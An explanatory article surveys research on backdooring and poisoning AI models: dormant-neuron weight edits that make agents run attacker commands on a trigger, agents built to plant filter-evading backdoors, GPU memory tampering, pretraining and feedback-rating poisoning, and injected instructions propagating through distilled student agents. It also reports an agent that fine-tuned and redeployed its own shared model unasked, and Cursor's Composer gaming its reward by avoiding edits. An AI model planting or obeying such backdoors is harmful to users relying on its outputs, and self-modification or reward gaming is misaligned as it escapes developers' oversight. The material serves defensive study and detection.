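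Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft asked how small an edit could take control of an agent. Their method, Lazarus, uses "dormant" neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own weights, and a dormant one can be removed with hardly any effect on the model's predictions. The researchers rewrote a few dormant neurons in the network's last layer of neurons. The outputs of the altered neurons stay close to zero on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears, they make the model produce the attacker's command one token at a time. A command requires roughly one neuron per token.

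Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer was enough to make Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for terminal work, produce a specific command in response to a trigger. The researchers fitted the edit using only 23 example runs, and the model then produced the command in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The researchers describe two larger models as equally vulnerable, but on Qwen3.6-27B the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

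The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics test and a test of terminal tasks. A small edit can still do serious damage, because a command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program, which can then do whatever the agent has permission to do. The command's format is more of an obstacle, because different agent programs expect different formats. When the researchers tried an edit on a format it had not been fitted to, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

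TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an edited Nemotron agent was asked to repair a web server. It worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script.

In a log, this would look a lot like prompt injection, because the agent does something harmful immediately after a tool returns some text. But the error message is one that any server might return, and it contains no instruction, so a filter that searches for injected instructions would find nothing. An unaltered copy of the model given the same log would presumably carry on with the repair. An investigator who assumes that the last text the agent read must have been malicious could spend a long time examining an uncompromised server.

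An owner who has the original weights can easily find the edit, because Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, while fine-tuning and quantization make small changes to many. An AI agent built the researchers a detector that doesn't need the original weights. It flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones. If a site hosted 100,000 checkpoints and 100 of them had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of those and about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct.

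### AI agents that edit weights

AI can now supply some of the expertise these attacks require. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 discovered the central idea behind Lazarus on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 agents carry out the whole attack without training the target model.

The targets were vision-language models, which take images as well as text, so images are part of their context too. Three of them screen images for unsafe content. The agents had to make each of these three rate any image as safe if it contained a hidden pattern of the agents' own design. The pattern could change each pixel value by at most 4 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, too little for a person to notice. An attacker could then get a banned image past the filter without changing the text prompt, which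 contains the moderation rules.

The attack worked on 93–100% of the images that the altered models would otherwise have flagged. Accuracy on images without the pattern stayed within 2 percentage points of the original. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights. The completed runs took 1 to 2.5 hours, and none cost more than $30. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six attempts on these models.

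Dabholkar and colleagues also had Opus 5.5 alter two models that read text in images so that the models would answer "1337" to any question about a marked document. The attack succeeded 78–100% of the time, depending on the model and the test. The rate was lowest on scanned receipts, many of which were tall and narrow. When the attack failed on these receipts, the model never gave the right answer and usually produced a garbled version of the attacker's text. A success rate that counts only exact matches therefore understates how often the trigger did harm.

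Quantizing the altered models sometimes removed the backdoor, but it often broke the model as well. One image filter kept its backdoor at both compression levels tested. Another gave malformed answers to nearly every ordinary image at one of those levels, although the unaltered version still worked there. Two people who run the tampered weights at different precisions could therefore report quite different faults in what they believe is the same model, one seeing a rare wrong answer and the other gibberish.

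Dabholkar and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find the edits. The agent could read a model's weights but couldn't run the model or compare it with a clean copy. It identified all seven successfully altered models and raised no false alarms. Seven is a small sample, though, and a detector that catches 65% of such edits would catch all seven about 5% of the time. The attacking agents also hadn't been trying to hide their edits from an auditor. The 91.4% from Microsoft's detector is probably a better guide to what an owner can expect today, at least for edits as concentrated as these.

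*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that some older file formats can run code as soon as a user loads the model, and that model-sharing sites responded with safer formats and security scanners that look for such code. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code, only numbers like those in the rest of the file, so a model that passes the usual scan could still have one. The two detection studies show that the paper is too pessimistic in arguing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from any other ability until the trigger appears.

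### Changing the weights in memory

To run a model, a server copies the weights from a file into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Anyone who changes that copy changes the weights, even if the file is untouched.

One way to corrupt a model's weights is to exploit a physical weakness in memory chips. A chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge in a tiny cell. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of cells so often that charge can leak from the next row and flip a bit there. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate this on a discrete NVIDIA GPU, the A6000. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked.

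A single flip can matter a great deal because of how computers store numbers. In the common 16-bit format, a weight normally has the value

w = ±2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where e is a five-bit number and m a ten-bit one. The highest bit of e is worth 16. If that bit flips from 0 to 1, the weight becomes 2^16 = 65,536 times larger, so 0.01 turns into about 655. Everything that the model computes from that weight then goes badly wrong. Lin and colleagues attacked five image-recognition models and reduced their accuracy by 56–80% with one flip.

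The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one. The victim's weights also have to be stored in a vulnerable part of memory, and Lin and colleagues assumed that error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair some flips, but it uses memory and can slow the GPU, so cloud companies let customers disable it.

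NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction as the main defence, but *GPUThor* (September 2026) found that it isn't secure. *GPUThor* also produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks. This increase makes the attack much more practical, because the eight flips reported earlier gave an attacker few chances to hit a useful bit.

Lin and colleagues reduced the models' general performance but did not make them respond to a trigger. They cite earlier work that planted backdoors by flipping bits, though this method requires changing particular ones. A sudden drop in quality on one machine is harder to recognise as an attack, since it could just as well be a serving fault like those that affected Claude in 2025.

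Someone who controls the server's own software can be more precise. CNN's October report *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) covers research by the security company Eclypsium. The researchers changed the weights, though the headline could also describe a change to the context or the surrounding software. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that they altered the weights remotely, which raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

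In Eclypsium's attack, the attacker first compromises the firmware or software of the computer that runs the model (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). Unlike Rowhammer, the attack doesn't depend on leaking charge. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium warns that a subtle change could bias a coding model towards insecure code, which would be much harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy.

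The demonstrations used NVIDIA's platform, and Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes NVIDIA as a partner in the work. NVIDIA responded to the reports by saying that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings, according to 何. Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of infrastructure, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. But nobody disputes that whoever controls the machine can change the numbers in its memory.

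A weight-level compromise made in memory may last only a few hours. When the server restarts, it reloads the weights from the file, which restores the original values if the file is clean. An attacker who still controls the machine can then repeat the attack, which Eclypsium says takes less than a minute.

Restarting the server can also destroy the evidence, because it replaces the corrupted weights in memory with a clean copy from the file. The file's hash will be correct, and an investigator who loads the file on another server for a crossed comparison will be comparing two clean copies. Both rows will look normal, even if users reported the problem accurately. To test the weights that produced the bad answers, the investigator has to save them from the server's memory before anyone restarts it.

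## Whether a change to the weights survives further training

Restarting a server removes a change made only in its memory, but a change saved in the checkpoint stays at least until someone alters the weights again. Developers routinely do this when they post-train their own pretrained models. Some also build agents by further training a model that another company released, as Cursor did when it made Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5. This later training might remove a backdoor by accident or leave it working in the finished product.

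### What persistence measures

Persistence under training is the attack success rate that remains after a stated amount of later training. If θ₁ is the compromised checkpoint and the developer trains it for n updates on data D, then

persistence = ASR(Train(θ₁, D, n))

where ASR is the attack success rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measure it this way after each stage of training. A persistence figure means little without D and n, because a backdoor that survives a hundred updates on one dataset may not survive thousands on another.

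*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) instead defines persistence as the attack's success rate after fine-tuning divided by its success rate before. A fall from 100% to 20% and a fall from 10% to 2% therefore both count as 20% persistence, although the first leaves a far more dangerous model.

Planted memories persist in a different sense, since they can remain after a change of checkpoint. A backdoor remains after every memory is deleted, but a day of fine-tuning may remove it. Anyone who calls an attack "persistent" should say whether it lasted through new sessions or new training.

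### Sleeper agents and poisoned pretraining

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known work on this question, Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models and then gave those models safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it hid the behaviour better and looked safe in tests. One backdoor made models write insecure code, and Zhan and colleagues report that it stayed active under reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

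Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that this may be unrealistic, because an attacker might only be able to put pages on the web. They therefore trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

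Three of the four attacks tested had a measurable effect after post-training. One made models produce gibberish after a trigger, and in some models it worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made models repeat their prompt, which could contain private information. The third had no trigger, and biased models towards a chosen product or a false fact whenever a user asked for the relevant comparison.

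The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, did not survive further training. It was the attack most similar to the one in *Sleeper Agents*, where the backdoor did survive. The trigger still often made the poisoned models give incoherent answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful reply, because they were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. So the experiment doesn't show that ordinary safety training would remove such a backdoor from a more capable model.

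### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. Every model then went through three further stages of training without poison: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks whose results a program can check. The attack counted as a success if the model's answer contained a command to download and run a script from the attacker's address.

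The researchers used two kinds of trigger. The rare string was a run of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary string was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up in a user's own request without any help from the attacker. The tests used paths that were not in the poisoned documents. For the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs, the results were:

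| Trigger | Measure | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | At least one success in 32 tries | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string | Success per answer | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one success in 32 tries | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Success per answer | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the model produced the command at least once in 32 separate answers. The per-answer rate is 50.9%, which is still very high. Hu and colleagues chose the 32-try measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is sensible for judging the total risk, but an investigator who wants to know what one test run is likely to show needs the per-answer rate.

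One rate can't be worked out from the other. If every answer had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 1.8%, this gives 44%, but the measured figure for the rare string was 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts. The command never appeared in 32 tries on roughly nine prompts in ten, and it appeared in about 17% of answers on the rest. An investigator who ran a single prompt hundreds of times could easily choose one on which this backdoor hardly ever works.

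The experiment also shows that measuring persistence as a ratio can be misleading. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once on only 30.2% of the prompts with an ordinary string. Dividing the post-training rate of 92.7% by that figure gives a persistence of 307%. But the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the early figure was a poor measure of what pretraining had put into the weights. The backdoor became visible after clean fine-tuning taught the model the format.

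Hu and colleagues also ran the controls that a crossed comparison needs. Models trained the same way without the poisoned data never produced the command, with or without the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without the trigger, and they did about as well as the clean models on ordinary tasks. This is strong evidence that the poisoned data caused the behaviour, and that a developer who tested only for ability would have missed it.

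The amount of poison such an attack needs is less clear. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would mean planting roughly 500,000 documents of the length used here. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual answers. With 250 documents, which was enough for the gibberish attack of Souly and colleagues, none of five runs produced the command after post-training. Results also varied widely among the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary string, which differed only in their random seed. The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%.

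### A backdoor in a model from somebody else

Zhan and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies a finished model with a backdoor. An unsuspecting developer then trains the model into a software engineering agent. A particular comment in a piece of code triggers the agent to try to upload a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer first fine-tunes the model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 records of an agent solving problems correctly, then gives it 150 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

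| Model | Backdoor | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | Original | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | Original | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | Strengthened | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Strengthened | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Strengthened | – | 37% | 36% |

These are per-answer rates, based on one answer to each of 100 test contexts, so the comparable figure from Hu and colleagues is 50.9%, not 92.7%. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the original backdoor but never all of it, and reinforcement learning left the remainder largely in place. In the lower rows, the attacker deliberately strengthened the backdoor before handing the model over. Survival rose at all three sizes, most of all in the 7B model. The figures for an ordinary backdoor are therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

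In a separate test that put the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the success rate for the original 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six contexts out of 100. The 7B model showed no change in the same test. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would happen again.

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning does little to remove a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model after a short period of reinforcement learning, and from 84.1% to 83.8% in a 9-billion-parameter one. *Malice in Agentland*, an earlier study that Zhan and colleagues discuss, also found almost no change in the rate. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only penalise what a model does during training, and the model won't show the backdoored behaviour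 if the trigger never appears. Another is that these runs may have changed the weights very little. Zhan and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times smaller for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning, and a twentieth as many updates. Their result shows that a backdoor survives a light round of reinforcement learning, but a much longer round might have more effect.

The 30B experiment has a weakness as a model of a real attack. The clean model solved 101 of 300 software tasks, but only 20 after the researchers inserted the backdoor. A developer who knew the original score would have seen that something was badly wrong with this copy, even without knowing about the trigger.

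### What wears a backdoor away

Clean training data doesn't contain the trigger, so it weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of changing weights that the model also uses for triggered text. Zhan and colleagues express this with a first-order approximation, which holds for a small step. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the attacker's action a high probability after the trigger. Let g_b be its gradient and g_c the gradient of the loss on the clean data. After one clean update with step size η,

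new L_b ≈ old L_b − η (g_b · g_c)

If the product g_b · g_c is negative, the clean update raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. If the product is close to zero, the update barely affects the backdoor, and if it is positive, the update strengthens it. The product was negative for the original backdoor at all three model sizes, which fits the large falls in the table. The starting value of L_b also matters, since a strongly learned association takes more training to undo.

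This also suggests why further training can stop helping. As a model comes to fit its clean examples, g_c tends to shrink, so repeating those examples changes the weights less and less. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7B model another 3,100 updates on its original data, the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. From a checkpoint near that point, 800 further updates on the same data left it at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new data brought it down to 2%. These last two runs differ in more than whether the data was new, because the run on new data was longer and used failed attempts at tasks. The researchers didn't check whether the agent was still useful afterwards. A backdoor with a true success rate of 2% would still produce no successes in 100 independent tests about 13% of the time.

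The method of fine-tuning matters as well. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction ΔW to add to them:

W′ = W + sΔW

Here s is a scaling factor. Full fine-tuning can overwrite the weights that carry a backdoor, but LoRA has to outweigh them. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, prove for a simple classifier that, under certain assumptions, the correction overrides the trigger if

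s > k × σ(W)/σ(ΔW)

where σ is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. The number k is larger when the original weights respond strongly to the trigger, and smaller when the correction clearly favours the right answer. In the language models they examined, σ(ΔW) was much smaller than σ(W), so ordinary LoRA rarely reached the threshold. These were mostly small models that sort text into categories, and the threshold may not carry over to agents. Still, a company's assurance that it has fine-tuned a model since a suspected compromise says little unless the company also says how.

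These factors explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Hubinger and colleagues taught their backdoors directly, with a lot of malicious data, shortly before the safety training. Zhang and colleagues spread their poisoned data through pretraining and wrote it as imitation chats. Hu and colleagues tried that approach too, and with the ordinary string it succeeded at least once in 32 tries on only 3.2% of prompts, compared with 92.7% for documents that stated the association in plain prose. They suggest that the prose teaches the model something like a fact, which clean chat training does not correct. The details of the data can also matter more than one would expect. In an earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment, which divided the data differently, 49% of attacks on the 3B model still worked after clean fine-tuning, compared with 8% in the later version.

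A backdoor can also stop working without disappearing from the weights. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. In these, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger plants a second backdoor with a known trigger to try to overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived fully or in part, and in some models the attacker's trigger now set off the defender's action. When the defender then trained the model to behave normally on the known trigger, nearly all the remaining original backdoors stopped working too.

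Huang and colleagues then looked at the internal activations of one repaired model. The model answered normally when given the original trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of detecting it. The incoherent answers in the jailbreak experiment of Zhang and colleagues may be a cruder sign that a trigger can still affect a model after the attacker's intended behaviour has gone. An attack success rate of zero is good for users, but it doesn't prove that the checkpoint was never compromised.

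### Why small open models do not settle the matter

The largest model in these experiments had 30 billion parameters, and the largest one poisoned during pretraining had 13 billion. The trend Hu and colleagues found may not extend to frontier models. The success rate for their ordinary string rose with every increase in model size, from 0.7% per answer at 0.6 billion parameters to 10.9% at 1.7 billion and 50.9% at 4 billion, and they expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But Zhan and colleagues found no such trend between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size for only one of their four attacks.

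Besides being larger, frontier models go through much more post-training on more varied data, which could gradually remove a backdoor that survived a few thousand updates. Many developers also add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. But a more capable model may learn a rare association better and retain it longer. Their agents only had to reproduce a fixed command, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker could plant subtler behavior, such as writing insecure code suited to each project.

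For a particular commercial model, it is equally unsupported to claim that post-training would have removed any backdoor or that poisoned pretraining data must have left one. To find out, someone with access to the checkpoints from before and after post-training would have to test both.

### When harmless training weakens safety

Later training can also weaken behaviour that the developer wants to keep, even when nobody has attacked the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples with no harmful content. The rate of unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

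Conflict between gradients explains only part of this. Guo and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with the model's safety training, and the rate of unsafe answers still reached 53%, compared with 76% for random examples. They argue that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last layers, which turn this recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from a safe version of the model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its preference for refusing over complying.

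The training was probably harsher than a careful developer would use. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after those 100 examples. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LoRA did far less damage. After 100 examples, the rate of unsafe answers was 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, though with 5,000 examples Llama's rose to 44.8%. LoRA's small corrections make it bad at removing a backdoor but seem to help it preserve a model's refusals.

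A crossed comparison would trace the Llama model's unsafe answers to its weights, but like Composer's invalid tool calls, they came from authorised training, not a compromise. A company whose customised assistant suddenly starts answering harmful requests should therefore check its latest fine-tune before looking for an intruder. The repair may need little data. In both models, Guo and colleagues reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples by training on ten safety examples, which brought the rate of unsafe answers to zero.

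## How manipulated conversations can end up in the weights

Developers take some of their training data from their users' conversations, so text that manipulated a model in one session can help train the next checkpoint, which then goes to every user.

### From a session to a checkpoint

For a conversation to reach other users through the weights, five things have to happen:

| Step | What has to happen | What would show it |
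|---|---|---|
| Recording | The company saves the conversation | A copy in its logs |
| Keeping | Nobody deletes it before the company assembles its training data | Retention and deletion records |
| Selection | It gets through the filters and into a training set | The conversation, or an edited version, in the final dataset |
| Training | A training run uses the dataset, and the model picks up the behaviour | The run's data list, and a comparison with a checkpoint trained without the conversation |
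| Release | The company puts the new checkpoint into service | A log of which checkpoint answered the affected users |

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) divides the poisoning of web text into steps in much the same way. A planted page has to be crawled and then survive text extraction and filtering before a model trains on it. Experiments that add poisoned text directly to a training set skip those steps.

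The companies' policies specify which conversations they may train on. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but it excludes Temporary Chats, as well as data from its business products and API unless the customer opts in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic may train on consumer Claude chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, but not on incognito chats, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic presented this as a new choice for users in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that Anthropic previously used such data only if people switched the setting on, whereas they now have to switch it off. Google trains on Gemini chats when the Keep Activity setting is on, according to the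 privacy notice quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms.

Rating an answer can override these settings. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google makes a similar exception for feedback. Anthropic stores the whole of a rated conversation for up to five years and may use it for training. It removes the user's ID first, which protects privacy but presumably makes it harder to discover that one person submitted hundreds of suspicious ratings.

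Whether an injected instruction can end up in the training data depends on how it reached the model. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive from its training data, unless someone copies it into the chat, but includes data collected when people use Claude for Chrome. An instruction hidden in a Drive file should therefore stay out, while one on a web page might get in. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of Anthropic's future training but can't undo training that has already happened.

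All of this shows only what a company is allowed to do. A user who knows that a chat was eligible for training still doesn't know whether the company selected it.

### Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

An attacker with an ordinary account can rate a model's answers but can't write them, so the model has to produce the false answer. To get it to do so, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, told the model to flip a coin and give a true answer on one side and a false one on the other. The simulated attacker gave a thumbs up whenever the false answer came up.

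A coin flip works well because training has most to change when the model is undecided. Suppose the false answer appears with probability p. The attacker can reward it in a fraction p of attempts and, in the toy model of training used earlier, each reward raises its score in proportion to 1 − p. The average push per attempt is then proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Capable models will play along with the request. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time on average.

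For the main experiment, the researchers invented an animal called a wag. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. They then asked it what a wag is, without mentioning a coin, and had it choose between a true and a false statement. It picked the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. When the attacker also added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt, the rate reached 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

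The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. In a test with fake financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones was enough to make the model choose the false headline 73% of the time. The untouched model chose it 34% of the time, so the attack accounts for only about half of the 73%.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples, the model went back to its original answers about wags and the financial news. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the poisoned answer 16% of the time. The attack had mostly taught the model which of two statements to pick, and had done much less to make it bring up the false one unprompted. Insecure code was an exception. After the standard attack, 60% of the programs the model wrote switched off a check that protects a connection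 from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

The training method also mattered. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, the paper reports an effect of 11% on the multiple-choice questions and 5% on the open ones. Even if the 11% is a rise and not a rate, it is far smaller than the rise of 46 to 60 points under KTO, though the paper calls the two comparable.

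*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, also lists gamed feedback as a way to poison post-training without inside access. Hillel and colleagues showed that training on such feedback can work, at least on small models. They put the ratings directly into the training set, so they didn't test whether fake feedback would get through a large company's data selection. Hundreds of chats that ask for a coin flip about the same obscure claim ought to be easy to filter out, although an attacker could vary the wording, as the researchers did in some tests.

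### A manipulated teacher

Developers often train a cheaper agent, the student, on records of a stronger one, the teacher, at work. If someone manipulates the teacher during recording, its mistakes end up in the student's training data. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this process in *Malice in Agentland*, from the original session to the trained student.

In a customer service test, the attacker controlled a tool that looked like a compliance logger. Its output contained an instruction for the teacher to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. In a web browsing test, the instruction was in hidden text on a page. Other AI models also checked the browsing records in two rounds, describing what the teacher had been doing and throwing out records that made little sense. The researchers then trained a student on the surviving records and showed it the same injected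 instruction.

| Test | Training records | Poisoned records | Student obeyed before training | Student obeyed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 4,000 | 200 | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 54,000 | 1,242 | 41% | 91.65% |

Boisvert and colleagues ask whether this is just prompt injection. The instruction is in the context each time, and some students would have obeyed it without the training. But training raised the rate by 83 points in one test and 51 in the other, so an investigator who looked only at the injected text would miss most of the cause. Part of the rise could have an innocent explanation, because the comparison is with students that had no extra training. A student trained on clean records might also have become better at following instructions it found in a tool's output.

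The poisoned student model would have looked like an improvement to its developer. Its success rate on ordinary customer service tasks rose from 23% to 44%, because most of the training records were good examples of how to do them.

Catching some of the poisoned records may not help much. The researchers ran the teacher's records through four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content. On the browsing data, the best result was 69% of poisoned records caught with no false alarms, which would leave nearly 400. In a separate test where the attacker wrote the browsing records directly, 225 were enough for the attack to work at least occasionally, and 454 gave a 99% success rate. On the customer service data, the most sensitive guardrail caught 21% of the poisoned records and flagged half of the clean ones, mostly because the clean ones contained addresses and card numbers. When the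 attacker wrote the customer service records directly, 40 poisoned records had no effect and 80 produced the attack about 1% of the time, but 100 produced it 97% of the time.

A developer can also end up with a backdoored model by starting from one that somebody else has poisoned, even if none of its own sessions are involved. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned such models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in customer service and 100% of the time in web browsing. By contrast, clean fine-tuning mostly removed the ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues studied. The backdoors in the first study may have lasted much better because the original poisoning was heavy, with poisoned examples making up half of the customer service data and a quarter of the browsing data.

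Defences that act after training did no better overall. One method looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer service tasks and all harmless browsing tasks. The researchers also asked GPT-5 models to judge each action as the agent took it. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action in web browsing without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. Customer service tasks often involve sending data to a server, so a judge has to understand the whole task to recognise a malicious action.

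### "I taught the model this, and now it does it for others"

People sometimes report that they talked a chatbot into an odd belief and that strangers later got the same answer. The idea is familiar from Tay, the chatbot Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. Such a report is good evidence that the conversation changed the weights only if some more ordinary explanations can be ruled out.

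Both people may have been affected by the same thing. If a web page makes the claim and the assistant retrieves it for both of them, neither conversation influenced the other. An edited system prompt or a newly released checkpoint could have the same effect. (If they share an account, stored memory is the likelier cause.)

The two people may also have asked their questions in the same way. Zephyr's 34% on the fake headlines shows how often a model can choose a particular falsehood without being taught it. If a leading question produces the same wrong answer a third of the time, many strangers who ask it will get that answer, and someone who had spent an hour "teaching" the model would naturally attribute those results to their own influence.

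Timing is the easiest test. A conversation can't have changed a checkpoint that finished training before the conversation took place. Even Cursor needs about five hours to produce a new version of Composer, so if a stranger gets the same answer ten minutes later, the cause is almost certainly something other than training on that conversation. If the answer appears months later, after a new release, training is a possible explanation, but the other steps still need evidence.

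A single conversation also supplies only one training example, or a handful if the company splits it up. In the customer service test, 40 poisoned records had no effect, and Hillel and colleagues needed about 100 ratings for a statistically significant effect. Larger models might learn from fewer, but these experiments give no reason to think a single chat would be enough. The claim would be much more credible if hundreds of people had taught the model the same made-up word, the old checkpoint couldn't explain it, and the new one explained it to unrelated users with search and memory off.

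### Shorter routes to the weights

Cursor's training process shows that ordinary use can change a model for everyone. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues turn billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals, update all the weights, and run tests before release. Part of the model's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The model, Composer, therefore began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The change in behavior came from the combined reactions of many users and a flaw in how Cursor scored them, not from any individual user.

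A single session can change an agent's weights if the agent has access to the model it runs on. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent that shared its model with an application it was maintaining. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem. Although they had not told it to train a model, the agent fine-tuned the shared one and deployed the new version for the application and for future copies of itself. In further experiments, models updated in this way memorised sensitive information or lost a learned refusal.

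The agent could do this only because it had the weights, the training tools and permission to deploy. Agents also proposed the process more reliably than they completed it, and they were less likely to suggest training when given an obvious way to fix the application instead. Still, an injected instruction that reached such an agent could presumably compromise the weights within hours. The evidence would be in the agent's command history, not in a training set built from users' chats.

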